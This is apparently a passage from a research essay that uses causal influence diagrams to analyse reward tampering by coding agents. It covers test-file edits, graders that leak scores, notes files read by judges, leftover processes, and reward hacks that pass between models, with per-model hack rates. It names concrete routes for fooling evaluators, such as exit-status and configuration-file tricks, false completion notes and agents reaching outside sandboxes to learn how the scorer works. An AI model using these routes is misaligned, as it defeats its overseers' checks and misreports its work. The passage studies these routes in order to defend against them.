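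Leftover files matter more when another agent continues the work. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests coding agents on 198 starting states that earlier agents left after failed attempts. For Terminal-Bench tasks, the saved state includes files, installed packages, configuration and live processes, so the second agent's initial state includes whatever the first agent's test runs wrote to the machine.

#### Scores that return to the agent

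An outside verifier can be secure against edits and still not be private. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* proposes a test in which a coding agent repairs a malfunctioning reinforcement-learning agent. In the 2026 paper's design, the coder works in one container. A second container holds an immutable copy of the environment and computes the repair score. The paper calls the scoring tamper-proof, because the coder cannot access the second container. The coder also has a scoring tool, however, and if the tool returns the score, the diagram has these arrows:

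```
repair → score ⇢ next action
Θ^R → score
```

The privacy assumption fails because the agent gains information about the grader, which it could use to fit its repair to the grader's flaws. The agent still cannot change Θ^R. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a training setup without the arrow that carries this information, where the verifier runs once after the episode and the trainer receives a single number.

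#### What expected outputs reveal

Formally, the reward function is uninformative if

```
P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t, Θ^R_1, …, Θ^R_t)  =  P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t)
```

A test file can satisfy the literal form of this condition. The state S_t contains the whole program, which determines what a command will print. A test that expects an empty list for an empty string therefore adds no information for someone who knows all the code.

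An agent rarely has all the code in its context, though. If it has not opened the function, a passing test tells it how the function behaves. The tampering paper covers unknown dynamics in a footnote. It represents them by a hidden parameter Θ^T and requires that Θ^T and the reward function have no common ancestor. In a software project they do have one, the developers' intention I, which shaped both the code and its tests:

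```
Θ^T ← I → Θ^R
```

Claim 2 therefore fails, but this can be harmless. An agent may edit a test to print an intermediate value, run the test and use the output to find a bug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this raises its chance of passing the restored tests from 0.6 to 0.7. The agent gains 0.1 by editing the test file, and the whole gain comes from a better program. If the tests were not restored, the agent could gain 0.4 by editing them so that they all pass, and the program might still be broken.

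A judge's prompt can reveal more than a test suite. *SWE-World* (2026) replaces the test runner with a language model, which receives the issue, the agent's changes, the lists of tests that must pass and the reference solution. The model writes a simulated test report and decides the reward. Since no program runs, the grader leaves no files in the workspace, and the agent's code cannot alter the checker in memory. But the reference solution is part of Θ^R, so an agent that could read the judge's prompt would learn the fix along with the criteria. The judge also reads the agent's changes as text, and that text can affect how it scores them.

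#### When the state contains the grader

If S_t means everything in the container, it includes the test files. A reward that depends on Θ^R_t then also depends on S_t, so the state-based assumption rules out nothing. Privacy fails automatically, because a test file that persists from one step to the next creates an arrow from Θ^R_t to S_{t+1}.

The analyst has to split the state before either assumption has content:

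```
S_t = (W_t, Θ^R_t)          W_t: everything except the grader

private:        no arrow Θ^R_t → W_t'
state-based:    R^k_t depends on W_t and Θ^R_k, but not on Θ^R_t for t ≠ k
```

Grading software does not by itself separate the agent's work from the files used to grade it. With Harbor, a designer can write a criterion as a function that takes the path of the workspace and returns a score, and the software averages the scores by weight. If an output file has weight 3 and a readme has weight 1, an agent that produces only the output file gets 0.75. These two criteria check only the product. A criterion that measures how much of the program the project's tests exercise would have to run whichever tests are in the folder, so it would open the path A → Θ^R_t → R even if its own code stayed the same. Some files also belong to both parts. For example, a regression test requested in an issue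 is a product of the work and also joins the project's test suite.

Running the verifier elsewhere can enforce the split. Harbor offers a mode in which the verifier has its own sandbox and sees only the files that the task copies to it. The mode's documentation lists two constraints. The verifier cannot inspect running processes, and tasks must write anything it needs to an agreed location. If the task is to start a server, the verifier may receive only a file about the server:

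```
server → status file → R
A → status file
```

An agent that can write the file the verifier reads can report that a server is running when it isn't. This is RF-input tampering. Moving the verifier outside the agent's environment can therefore close the path through the reward function while opening one through its input. A task can avoid this if trusted software produces the file instead of the agent.

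### Graders that score the whole trace

Some graders assess how the agent worked as well as what it produced. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) presents a benchmark where agents look for the cause of a wrong figure in a database. In one case, daily revenue reads $124 million instead of $127 million because a table supplies the previous day's exchange rates. One agent names the table after following the data back through the intermediate tables. Another names it after glancing at the final figure and a log. Both answers are correct and could leave the workspace in the same state, but only the first counts as grounded in evidence.

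A check of the final state would miss this difference. Kwok and colleagues tried simple repairs that involved no diagnosis, such as filling in missing values or deleting duplicate rows. These restored the expected output on 50.9% of 53 tasks while identifying the faulty object on only 5.7%. For a whole trajectory T, the reward is

```
R(T) = α·[answer correct] + β·F1(T) − λ·cost(T)
```

F1 combines the share of the reference path that the agent inspected with the share of its inspections that were on the path. If the path has three objects and an agent opens exactly those, F1 is 1. If it also opens nine others, F1 falls to 0.4.

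An appendix describes a more general grader called a reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads the steps of the episode in order. It changes state each time the agent finds a required piece of evidence, and it accepts the episode only if the agent confirms the cause after finding all the required evidence. The reward depends on the order of events, so it is not a function of the current workspace.

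A grader that depends on the machine's state u_t breaks the state-based assumption as written. Adding u_t to the environment's state S_t easily fixes this, because the pair (S_t, u_t) contains everything the grader needs. Everitt and colleagues likewise note that their remedies for reward function tampering can use rewards that depend on the full history.

The repair fails if the trace displays a grader that the agent can edit. Suppose an agent weakens a visible test and runs it, and a judge with untouched instructions reads the transcript:

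```
A1 → Θ^R_2 → O2 → R^1
```

The transcript shows the edited test passing, and the judge may give credit for it. Restoring the judge's instructions doesn't prevent this, because the edited test still affects the score through the judge's input. The coverage score in *DataTrace* avoids this path because it uses the tools' record of which objects the agent opened, not the contents the agent saw. The agent must also be unable to alter the record. Harbor, for instance, reserves a folder for agents' own logs, which would be a poor source for a trace grader.

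Kwok and colleagues use path coverage in their experiments and leave the full reward machine to future work. After training with the coverage signal, the share of correct diagnoses that were also grounded rose from 83.7% to 94.6% on a matched held-out batch, and accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. On the benchmark's fixed test set, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 5 of 128 cases both before and after training. Its grounded answers rose from two to four, a difference well within chance. The researchers also acknowledge that coverage does not show that the answer depended on the evidence. An agent can earn reward by opening the right tables without using them, which games the reward function without altering it.

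### Beliefs in editable files

The tampering paper's second remedy for RF-input tampering bases the reward on the agent's beliefs. A predictive model, Θ^PM, summarizes what the agent has done and seen in a belief state B_t, and the reward function scores B_t instead of the latest observation. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the agent can remember that it added the fakes, so a reward function that interprets its beliefs correctly will not count them.

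The beliefs can change meaning if the predictive model changes. One model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a later one encodes it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes these numbers as input would then encourage the opposite behavior. Claims 8 and 9 extend the earlier results to this case. A TI-considering agent may have reason to preserve its predictive model, and a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence it. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, so that neither Θ^PM nor B_t affects the world except through the agent's actions.

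A language model's weights and context can satisfy this during an episode. Notes that it keeps in a file do not. A notes file N acts as part of the agent's beliefs, because later calls read it, and as part of the workspace, because other programs and people can read it too:

```
A1 → N_2 ⇢ A2
N_2 → S3
N_2 → R        (if the grader reads the notes)
```

The last arrow matters most. A developer might have a judge read the notes to find out what the agent believes about its progress, which creates the path A1 → N_2 → R. The agent may then gain by writing that the task is complete. In the 2021 design, learning to predict observations ties the beliefs to the world. Nothing similar constrains the notes, and if the judge's score is the reward, training reinforces whatever notes score well. Claim 9 does not cover the notes. A grader that ignores them removes this path but leaves the others, and restoring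 the test files does not change the notes.

Notes can also outlast the episode. If developers repeatedly revise a file of notes or instructions and keep the versions that score best, they are optimizing the text even if the weights stay fixed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares persistent prompts, weights and output selection as places where optimization can exploit an evaluator's mistakes. The comparison rests on a small constructed example and published results. A diagram of this process needs a separate decision node for the notes, because selection by score favors text that raises later scores.

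The user's beliefs raise a related problem. The tampering paper treats the intended reward function as fixed, although a person's view of the task can change after reading what an agent writes. An informal extension of its diagrams, which comes without experiments, lets the intended function change with the agent's actions. A TI-considering agent then has a further path:

```
A1 → Θ^R_*,2 → Θ^R_2 ⇢ A2 → S3 → R^1_3
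```

The agent may gain by influencing the user not to change the current reward function. A TI-ignoring agent cannot gain this way. Direct learning protects against reward function tampering when the intended function is fixed, but it does worse here because changing the user's view changes the reward.

In a coding project, an agent's notes could claim that a correct test is outdated, and a developer who believes them might change it:

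```
notes → developer's beliefs → next round's tests
```

This is the legitimate route for corrections if the claim is true, and feedback tampering if it is false. Scoring the current episode with the original tests prevents an immediate gain, and ordinary updates do not credit the episode with the next round's scores. The informal analysis suggests separating human feedback more strictly, by using feedback on one agent's output only to train a fresh agent. The first agent then gains nothing from persuading the user, but the user's changed beliefs still affect the fresh agent's reward. The first agent also influences the fresh agent's actions directly if the fresh agent inherits the notes file.

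## Whether a fixed set of nodes can describe an open environment

A causal influence diagram has a finite set of nodes chosen in advance, but new things keep turning up in a coding agent's environment. A notes file that remains after an episode ends appears in the diagram only if the analyst thinks of it, and the same goes for caches, leftover processes and messages between agents.

The size of an open environment does not by itself prevent a fixed set of nodes from describing it. In the tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues assume finite sets of states and actions, but these can be very large. For an agent that acts in the wider world, they suggest taking the physical state of the entire universe as S_t, which is far larger than the state of a container with 10,000 files. They also expect that dividing continuous time into small enough steps makes little difference.

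The hard part of drawing a causal influence diagram is choosing the variables and justifying the arrows left out. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls analysis with these diagrams descriptive because it identifies an agent's incentives from a given causal graph. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* likewise defines its diagrams over a given set of random variables.

### What a missing arrow claims

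A single path can permit an incentive, so to rule out an incentive an analyst has to be right about every path, including those she never considered. Suppose forty paths could lead from the agent to the grader, and she is 98% sure that each one is closed. If her errors are independent, the chance that all forty are closed is 0.98^40, or about 45%.

Leaving out a node is not a mistake in itself. If the agent's actions reach the grader through a cache Z, the analyst can drop Z as long as she keeps the influence that ran through it:

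```
full graph:              A → Z → Θ^R → R
Z left out, correct:     A → Θ^R → R
Z left out, wrong:       A        Θ^R → R
```

To be complete, a graph needs an arrow wherever one of its variables can affect another by any route, but it doesn't need a node for everything in the container. Omitting a common cause doesn't affect the path criterion, which only follows arrows forward, but it can hide an open path in a value-of-information analysis.

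Some routes run outside the environment the designers had in mind. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an OpenAI evaluation in which agents in separate sandboxes reached outside systems, apparently most often to learn how the scorer worked.

### Coarse nodes and fine nodes

If a single node S represents the whole container, the diagram of an episode is A → S → R. The criterion correctly permits an incentive on S, but this is useless because fixing a bug and rewriting the tests both change S.

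Merging nodes does at least err on the safe side. Every directed path in a fine graph survives the merger, so if the coarse graph has no path through a group of files, no file in the group has one either. But merging can create paths that don't exist. Suppose the agent can write to a scratch folder that the grader never reads, and the grader reads a test folder that the agent cannot change:

```
fine:      A → scratch        tests → R
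merged:    A → {scratch, tests} → R
```

The merged diagram permits an incentive on the pair, although neither folder has one. Merging can also produce a loop, which the definition forbids. A compiler reads a source file and writes a cached binary, so a node that contains both files would come both before and after the compiler.

Giving every file its own node at each tool call avoids these errors, but with 10,000 files and 50 tool calls, the diagram has 500,000 file nodes. A single command can copy any file over any other, so each step could need 100 million arrows between files. A computer can search such a graph, but the search will rule out very little, because almost every file lies on some path to the score. A more useful diagram groups files that the agent can affect in the same way and that the grader uses in the same way.

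### Arrows that exist only in some states

*Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes a graph that is fully connected from one time step to the next. In any particular state, however, the agent's action affects only a few things. The same is true of a container. Suppose the test files are read-only, but a setup command in the project can reset the permissions P. After the second call, the tests are:

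```
Θ^R_3  =  Θ^R_2                  if P_2 = locked
Θ^R_3  =  whatever A2 writes     if P_2 = open
```

An influence diagram has one set of arrows for all cases, so it must include A2 → Θ^R_3 even if the folder is open in only one episode in a thousand. The resulting diagram permits the same incentive on the tests as one in which the folder is always open.

*Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013) describes the general problem for networks without decisions. Some variables are independent only when other variables take particular values, and arrows alone cannot express this. A static graph gains arrows as the number of possible environment states grows, and only a missing arrow rules out a direct dependence between two variables.

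### Files, processes and sub-agents created during the episode

Some graders load files that did not exist when the episode began. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a submission is a main program plus any auxiliary files the model writes, and the test runner loads both. A diagram with one node for each file present at the start would have no node for a configuration file the model adds, and so no path through it.

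The analyst could give every possible file a node whose value is "absent" until someone creates the file. With names of 20 characters drawn from 26 letters, ten digits and a hyphen, this would require about 2 × 10^31 nodes. A single node for "any other file in the folder" is more practical, but it brings back the coarse diagram for the files nobody anticipated.

Sub-agents are harder to represent because they make choices. When a tool call starts a helper model, the helper's calls are decision nodes if training rewards its tokens for the episode's score, and chance nodes if the helper is frozen. In both cases, the number of nodes depends on an earlier decision. An analyst can fix the number by setting a limit of, say, eight helpers with fifty calls each and giving unused calls a dummy value, but this adds 400 nodes even if the episode never starts a helper.

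### Processes that are still running at scoring time

The two-call diagram ends with S3 → R, as if scoring took no time. In practice the trainer restores the tests, runs them and reads the log. A background process B that the first call started may still be active during all three steps:

```
A1 → B
B → restored tests → log → R
B → log → R
```

Restoring the tests from an untouched copy does not remove these paths, because B acts after the copy is in place. The agent takes its last action before scoring begins, but its influence continues through B. Stopping every process before scoring would remove B, but it would also break any task that asks the agent to start a server.

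The order of events is not fixed either. Three steps by the grader and three by B can interleave in 20 ways. If B both reads and writes the log, B affects the log in some orders and the log affects B in others, so a diagram with one node for each would contain a loop. The 2021 remedy of finer time steps does work here, since a node for the log at each moment removes the loop, but the analyst still has to know that B exists.

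### Several agents sharing code and plans

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* measures what can pass along that arrow in the diagram. The researchers took two of the small models that had learned to exploit the leaky evaluator during training and showed their work to fourteen "clean" target models that had not gone through this training.

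A submission counted as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of three known mechanisms, passed the leaky evaluator, and failed the strict one. One mechanism acts on the exit status of the test process, one on the comparison of results, and one on a configuration file that the runner loads. Test cases copied into the program do not count, so the figures understate gaming overall.

In the simplest experiment, a target wrote its own solution after seeing k passing submissions that a source had written for other tasks. The table gives the share of the target's submissions that were confirmed hacks:

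| Target | Configuration-file source, k = 3 | Configuration-file source, k = 10 | Exit-status source, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The source models had 14 and 12 billion parameters and were much weaker than most of these targets. The paper suggests that a configuration file looks like reusable test infrastructure, while a bare exit call looks unrelated to the task. The table does not show whether a low rate means that a model refuses the trick or cannot copy it.

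GPT-5.5's low figures also did not last once it got feedback. When its first attempt failed and the evaluator returned the error messages, it produced a confirmed hack in 14.5% of episodes with k = 3 and 24.9% with k = 10. These percentages cover only episodes that began with a failure, so they are not directly comparable with the table.

With M for the shared submissions, the arrows are:

```
A^source → R^source
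A^source → M ⇢ A^target → R^target
```

The source's training reward came from its own submissions. No path leads from M to R^source, so the criterion rules out an incentive for the source to influence the target. The influence occurs anyway, because the target reads M and imitates it. The targets received no training in these experiments, so they did not learn to copy the hack from reward either. A correct incentive diagram for each agent would therefore miss the main finding. If developers trained both agents on one team score, the path A^source → M ⇢ A^target → R would exist, and the criterion would permit the incentive.

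The researchers also used each target's passing submissions as the examples for the next agent, so the original source dropped out after one step. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions mostly diluted the hacks. On tasks that the target solved at most half the time alone, hacks persisted in several chains. In the chains that began with the exit-status source, Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more often as the chain went on, and its code contained more frequent and more persuasive justifications.

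A theorem in the paper explains why difficulty matters. Let x_t be the share of hacks among passing submissions at step t. When x_t is small, a target with k examples sees exactly one hack with a probability of about k·x_t. It then adopts the hack with probability θ_1. Without any hacked examples it solves the task with probability u_0. Dividing the new hacks by all the new passes gives:

```
x_{t+1}  ≈  (k·θ_1 / u_0) · x_t
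```

With k = 5 and θ_1 = 0.1, the factor is 1.25 if the target solves 40% of tasks, so hacks spread. If it solves 90%, the factor is 0.56 and they die out. The theorem assumes that agents draw their examples independently and never hack without having seen a hack.

Hacks can also pass between models through plain-language plans. When the configuration-file source wrote only a plan and another model implemented it in a single attempt, 0.2% to 16.0% of problems ended in a confirmed hack, depending on the implementing model. When the planner could revise its plan after feedback, the highest rate was 40.9%. With a clean planner, the rate never exceeded 1.0%.

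Influence can also run through the choice of which agent does a task. Orchestrators picked one of four coders for each task after seeing the coders' earlier submissions and pass records. Several orchestrators chose the coder that hacked more often than a clean version of the same model. An earlier hack thus affected which agent made the next decision, but in an influence diagram each decision node belongs to one agent from the start.

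Every model produced fewer hacks when the coder reviewed its own work, though most still produced some. Separate verifier models blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers let more hacks through when they could see that the leaky evaluator had passed the submission, because the evaluator's result could then influence their decision, which adds an arrow to the diagram.

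### Unrolling over time

The oldest fix is to give each variable a separate node at each time step. Everitt and colleagues do this in the tampering paper, using three-step episodes to keep the diagrams readable, and they note that real episodes are usually much longer. Unrolling the diagram this way prevents loops and separates permissions before a change from those after it. The single-decision theorem still applies if the decision is the policy for the whole episode. But unrolling repeats the arrows drawn for one step, so an arrow missing from that step is missing from all of them.

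### Labels and trees for changing arrows

*Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (2020) uses graphs in which each arrow is labeled with the contexts where it vanishes. The graph leaves out only arrows that are absent in every context. To analyze one context, the analyst deletes the arrows that vanish there. If two variables are separated in the smaller graph, they are independent in that context.

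The locked test folder shows what labels can add. Suppose each call runs a single command and the folder starts locked. The arrow A1 → Θ^R_2 then vanishes, since an edit needs an open folder:

```
one call:     A1 → P_2          Θ^R_1 → Θ^R_2 → R
two calls:    A1 → P_2 → Θ^R_3 → R
```

In an episode with one call, the labelled graph rules out an incentive on the tests, which the static graph could not do. With two calls, the agent can open the folder and then write to it, so the incentive is possible again. An agent can reach more contexts in a longer episode. Labels help most when the agent cannot change the context, for instance because the permissions belong to another user's account.

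Researchers have also developed ways to learn such graphs from data. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (2024) covers contexts that, like P here, are affected by other variables in the system. It distinguishes a single union graph from the separate graphs for each context. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) extends the idea to unrecorded contexts and includes a three-variable example in which one link switches on and off. Both methods find causal links, not incentives. They also need data from the context in question, so if an agent never opened the folder, they could not use its records to find the arrow that appears when it does.

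Probability trees go further by giving up the fixed graph. A tree branches at each event, and what can happen next depends on the branch. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) argues that some problems do not fit any single causal graph, because earlier events determine which dependencies hold later. A tree can include a file only on the branches where the agent creates it. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (2020) provides procedures for computing the effects of interventions and answering counterfactual questions on such trees.

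The drawback of a probability tree is that it is larger than a graph wherever both representations work. A tree with ten options at each of fifty calls has 10^50 leaves. *Active learning of causal probability trees* (2022) presents a method that found the correct causal order with fewer samples than the methods it was compared with, including on a problem with a context-dependent relation, but that problem had only three variables. The method's computing load comes from summing over all causal hypotheses and outcomes.

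### Composing smaller models

Benthall and Lujan propose building a large diagram from smaller ones. Their structural causal decision models may contain root variables, which have no parents and no probability distribution yet. Two models connect where a variable in one is a root in the other, and the shared variables form the bridge. For a coding episode, one model could cover the agent's work and the other the grader, with the submitted files as the bridge.

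Their Theorem 7 gives a condition under which the later model can be solved without knowing the decision rules of the earlier one. With Y for the bridge, D_2 for the later decisions, Pa(D_2) for what the agent knows when it makes them, and U_2 for the later utilities, the condition is:

```
Y  ⊥  U_2  |  D_2, Pa(D_2)
```

With 1,000 possible policies in each model and ten possible bridge values, a search needs about 11,000 steps instead of a million. But the condition fails for a plain grader, which produces a score and makes no decisions. There is then nothing to condition on, and the submitted files affect the score. The failure is harmless, because a grader without decisions has no decision rule that could depend on the agent's. The theorem would be more useful for an agent that works in two stages.

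For tampering, the bridge itself matters more than the theorem. Benthall and Lujan's example is a consumer who saves in one period and spends in the next. Savings alone connect the two periods until the consumer forms habits, so that heavy spending now makes the same spending less satisfying later. Past consumption then has a second route into later utility, and the bridge has to include it. A background process is a second route of the same kind between the agent's work and the grader:

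```
files only:            bridge = {submitted files}
process running:       bridge = {submitted files, B}
```

With composition, a modeler has to justify one short list of what the two models share instead of thousands of missing arrows. Running a verifier in its own sandbox and passing it only named files comes close to enforcing that list. But the framework can't be used to work out what belongs on the list, because its definition assumes that the two models share nothing except the bridge. Benthall and Lujan work through consumption, portfolio and memory problems, all with a single agent, and leave models with several agents to future work.

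### Diagrams that a language model revises

If the environment changes during the episode, the diagram could change with it. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language model draw an influence diagram of its task before it acts. The model adds nodes and arrows by calling functions, and another function checks for loops and disconnected parts. The software then turns the diagram into text and places it in the agent's prompt. After each step, the model may add or change nodes.

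In one task, the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the conversation turns out to be about a planned theft. The initial diagram could not include this risk. The revised one did, and the agent refused. The results show where revision makes a difference:

| Benchmark | Refusals of risky tasks, diagram fixed | Refusals of risky tasks, diagram revised |
|---|---|---|
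| MobileSafetyBench (operating a phone) | 37.1% | 80.0% |
| RedCode-Exec (running harmful code) | 46.4% | 46.9% |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests of many kinds) | 85.2% | 86.9% |

On the phone tasks, some risks emerge only as the agent works, while in the other two benchmarks the first instruction usually contains them. Revision also raised the completion rate on harmless phone tasks from 48.6% to 60.0%, but it cost 2.7 times as much per step on the phone tasks and about twice as much on the other benchmarks.

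These experiments measured what the agents did, not whether the diagrams were correct. The checking function accepts any well-formed graph, even one missing a path that exists in the environment, and the method applies no incentive theorem to the result. How much the graph itself contributes is also unclear. The method costs roughly three times as much per action as ordinary safety prompts, and some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. A comparison with equally long free-form reasoning would help settle this.

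Planted instructions can also introduce errors into a diagram that the agent draws. On ten phone tasks where a message contained such instructions, the agent with GPT-4o as its model avoided the harm in seven when it used a diagram and in one under the ordinary safety prompt. With Qwen2.5-72B it avoided the harm in three either way. Hahm, Jin and colleagues observed that Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro had added incorrect nodes in response to the planted text. None of these tasks involved a reward or a grader. A developer who used an agent's own diagram to learn whether the agent could tamper would be relying on the agent's output as evidence about the agent, as with the notes file.

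### Deriving arrows from permissions

An operating system already keeps a partial record of what can affect what. If the agent's commands run under one user account and the grader under another, the permissions of the two accounts give the arrows. In this invented example, an arrow runs from the agent to whatever it can write, and to the score from whatever the grader reads:

| Location | Agent can write | Grader reads | On a path from agent to score |
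|---|---|---|---|
| program folder | yes | yes | yes |
| test folder | no | yes | no |
| package cache | yes | yes | yes |
| scratch folder | yes | no | no |

An analyst who considered only the tests would have missed the package cache. The agent can also affect files indirectly. If a cleanup program reads the scratch folder and has permission to write to the test folder, the path A → scratch → cleanup → tests → R lets the agent affect both folders.

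The method also covers files that do not exist yet, because it replaces a list of files with the rule that any file the agent can write and the grader reads lies on a path to the score. Other fields have developed formal tools for such rules. In *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, Ibeling and Icard (2019) observe that causal models with a clear interpretation typically assume a fixed, finite set of variables, and they develop axioms for models without that assumption. One of their examples is a radar screen, where a given number of blips is consistent with any number of aircraft. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) describes languages in which the existence of one object can depend on objects created earlier, as a log file depends on the program that writes it.

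*Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) shows how to reason about unnamed objects. It adds as many generic names as the rules have nested "for every" or "there is" phrases. The rule above has one such phrase, so one generic file can stand for all unlisted files. The paper covers probabilities but not decisions or utilities, so the path criterion would still need a proof for diagrams of this kind.

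Permissions can justify omitting an arrow only if the system enforces them and they cover every channel. An arrow that file permissions had removed can return through shared memory, a network connection, or a service that accepts the agent's requests and runs with wider rights. Permissions can also change during the episode, which brings back the problem of the locked folder.

The closest thing to a test is Atinafu and Cohen's scripted attacks, whose outcomes matched the four access regimes. Their workspace was small enough for a person to draw the diagrams by hand. Deriving the diagrams automatically would be more useful for a large project, where file logs and hashes could be used to check some of the predicted arrows.
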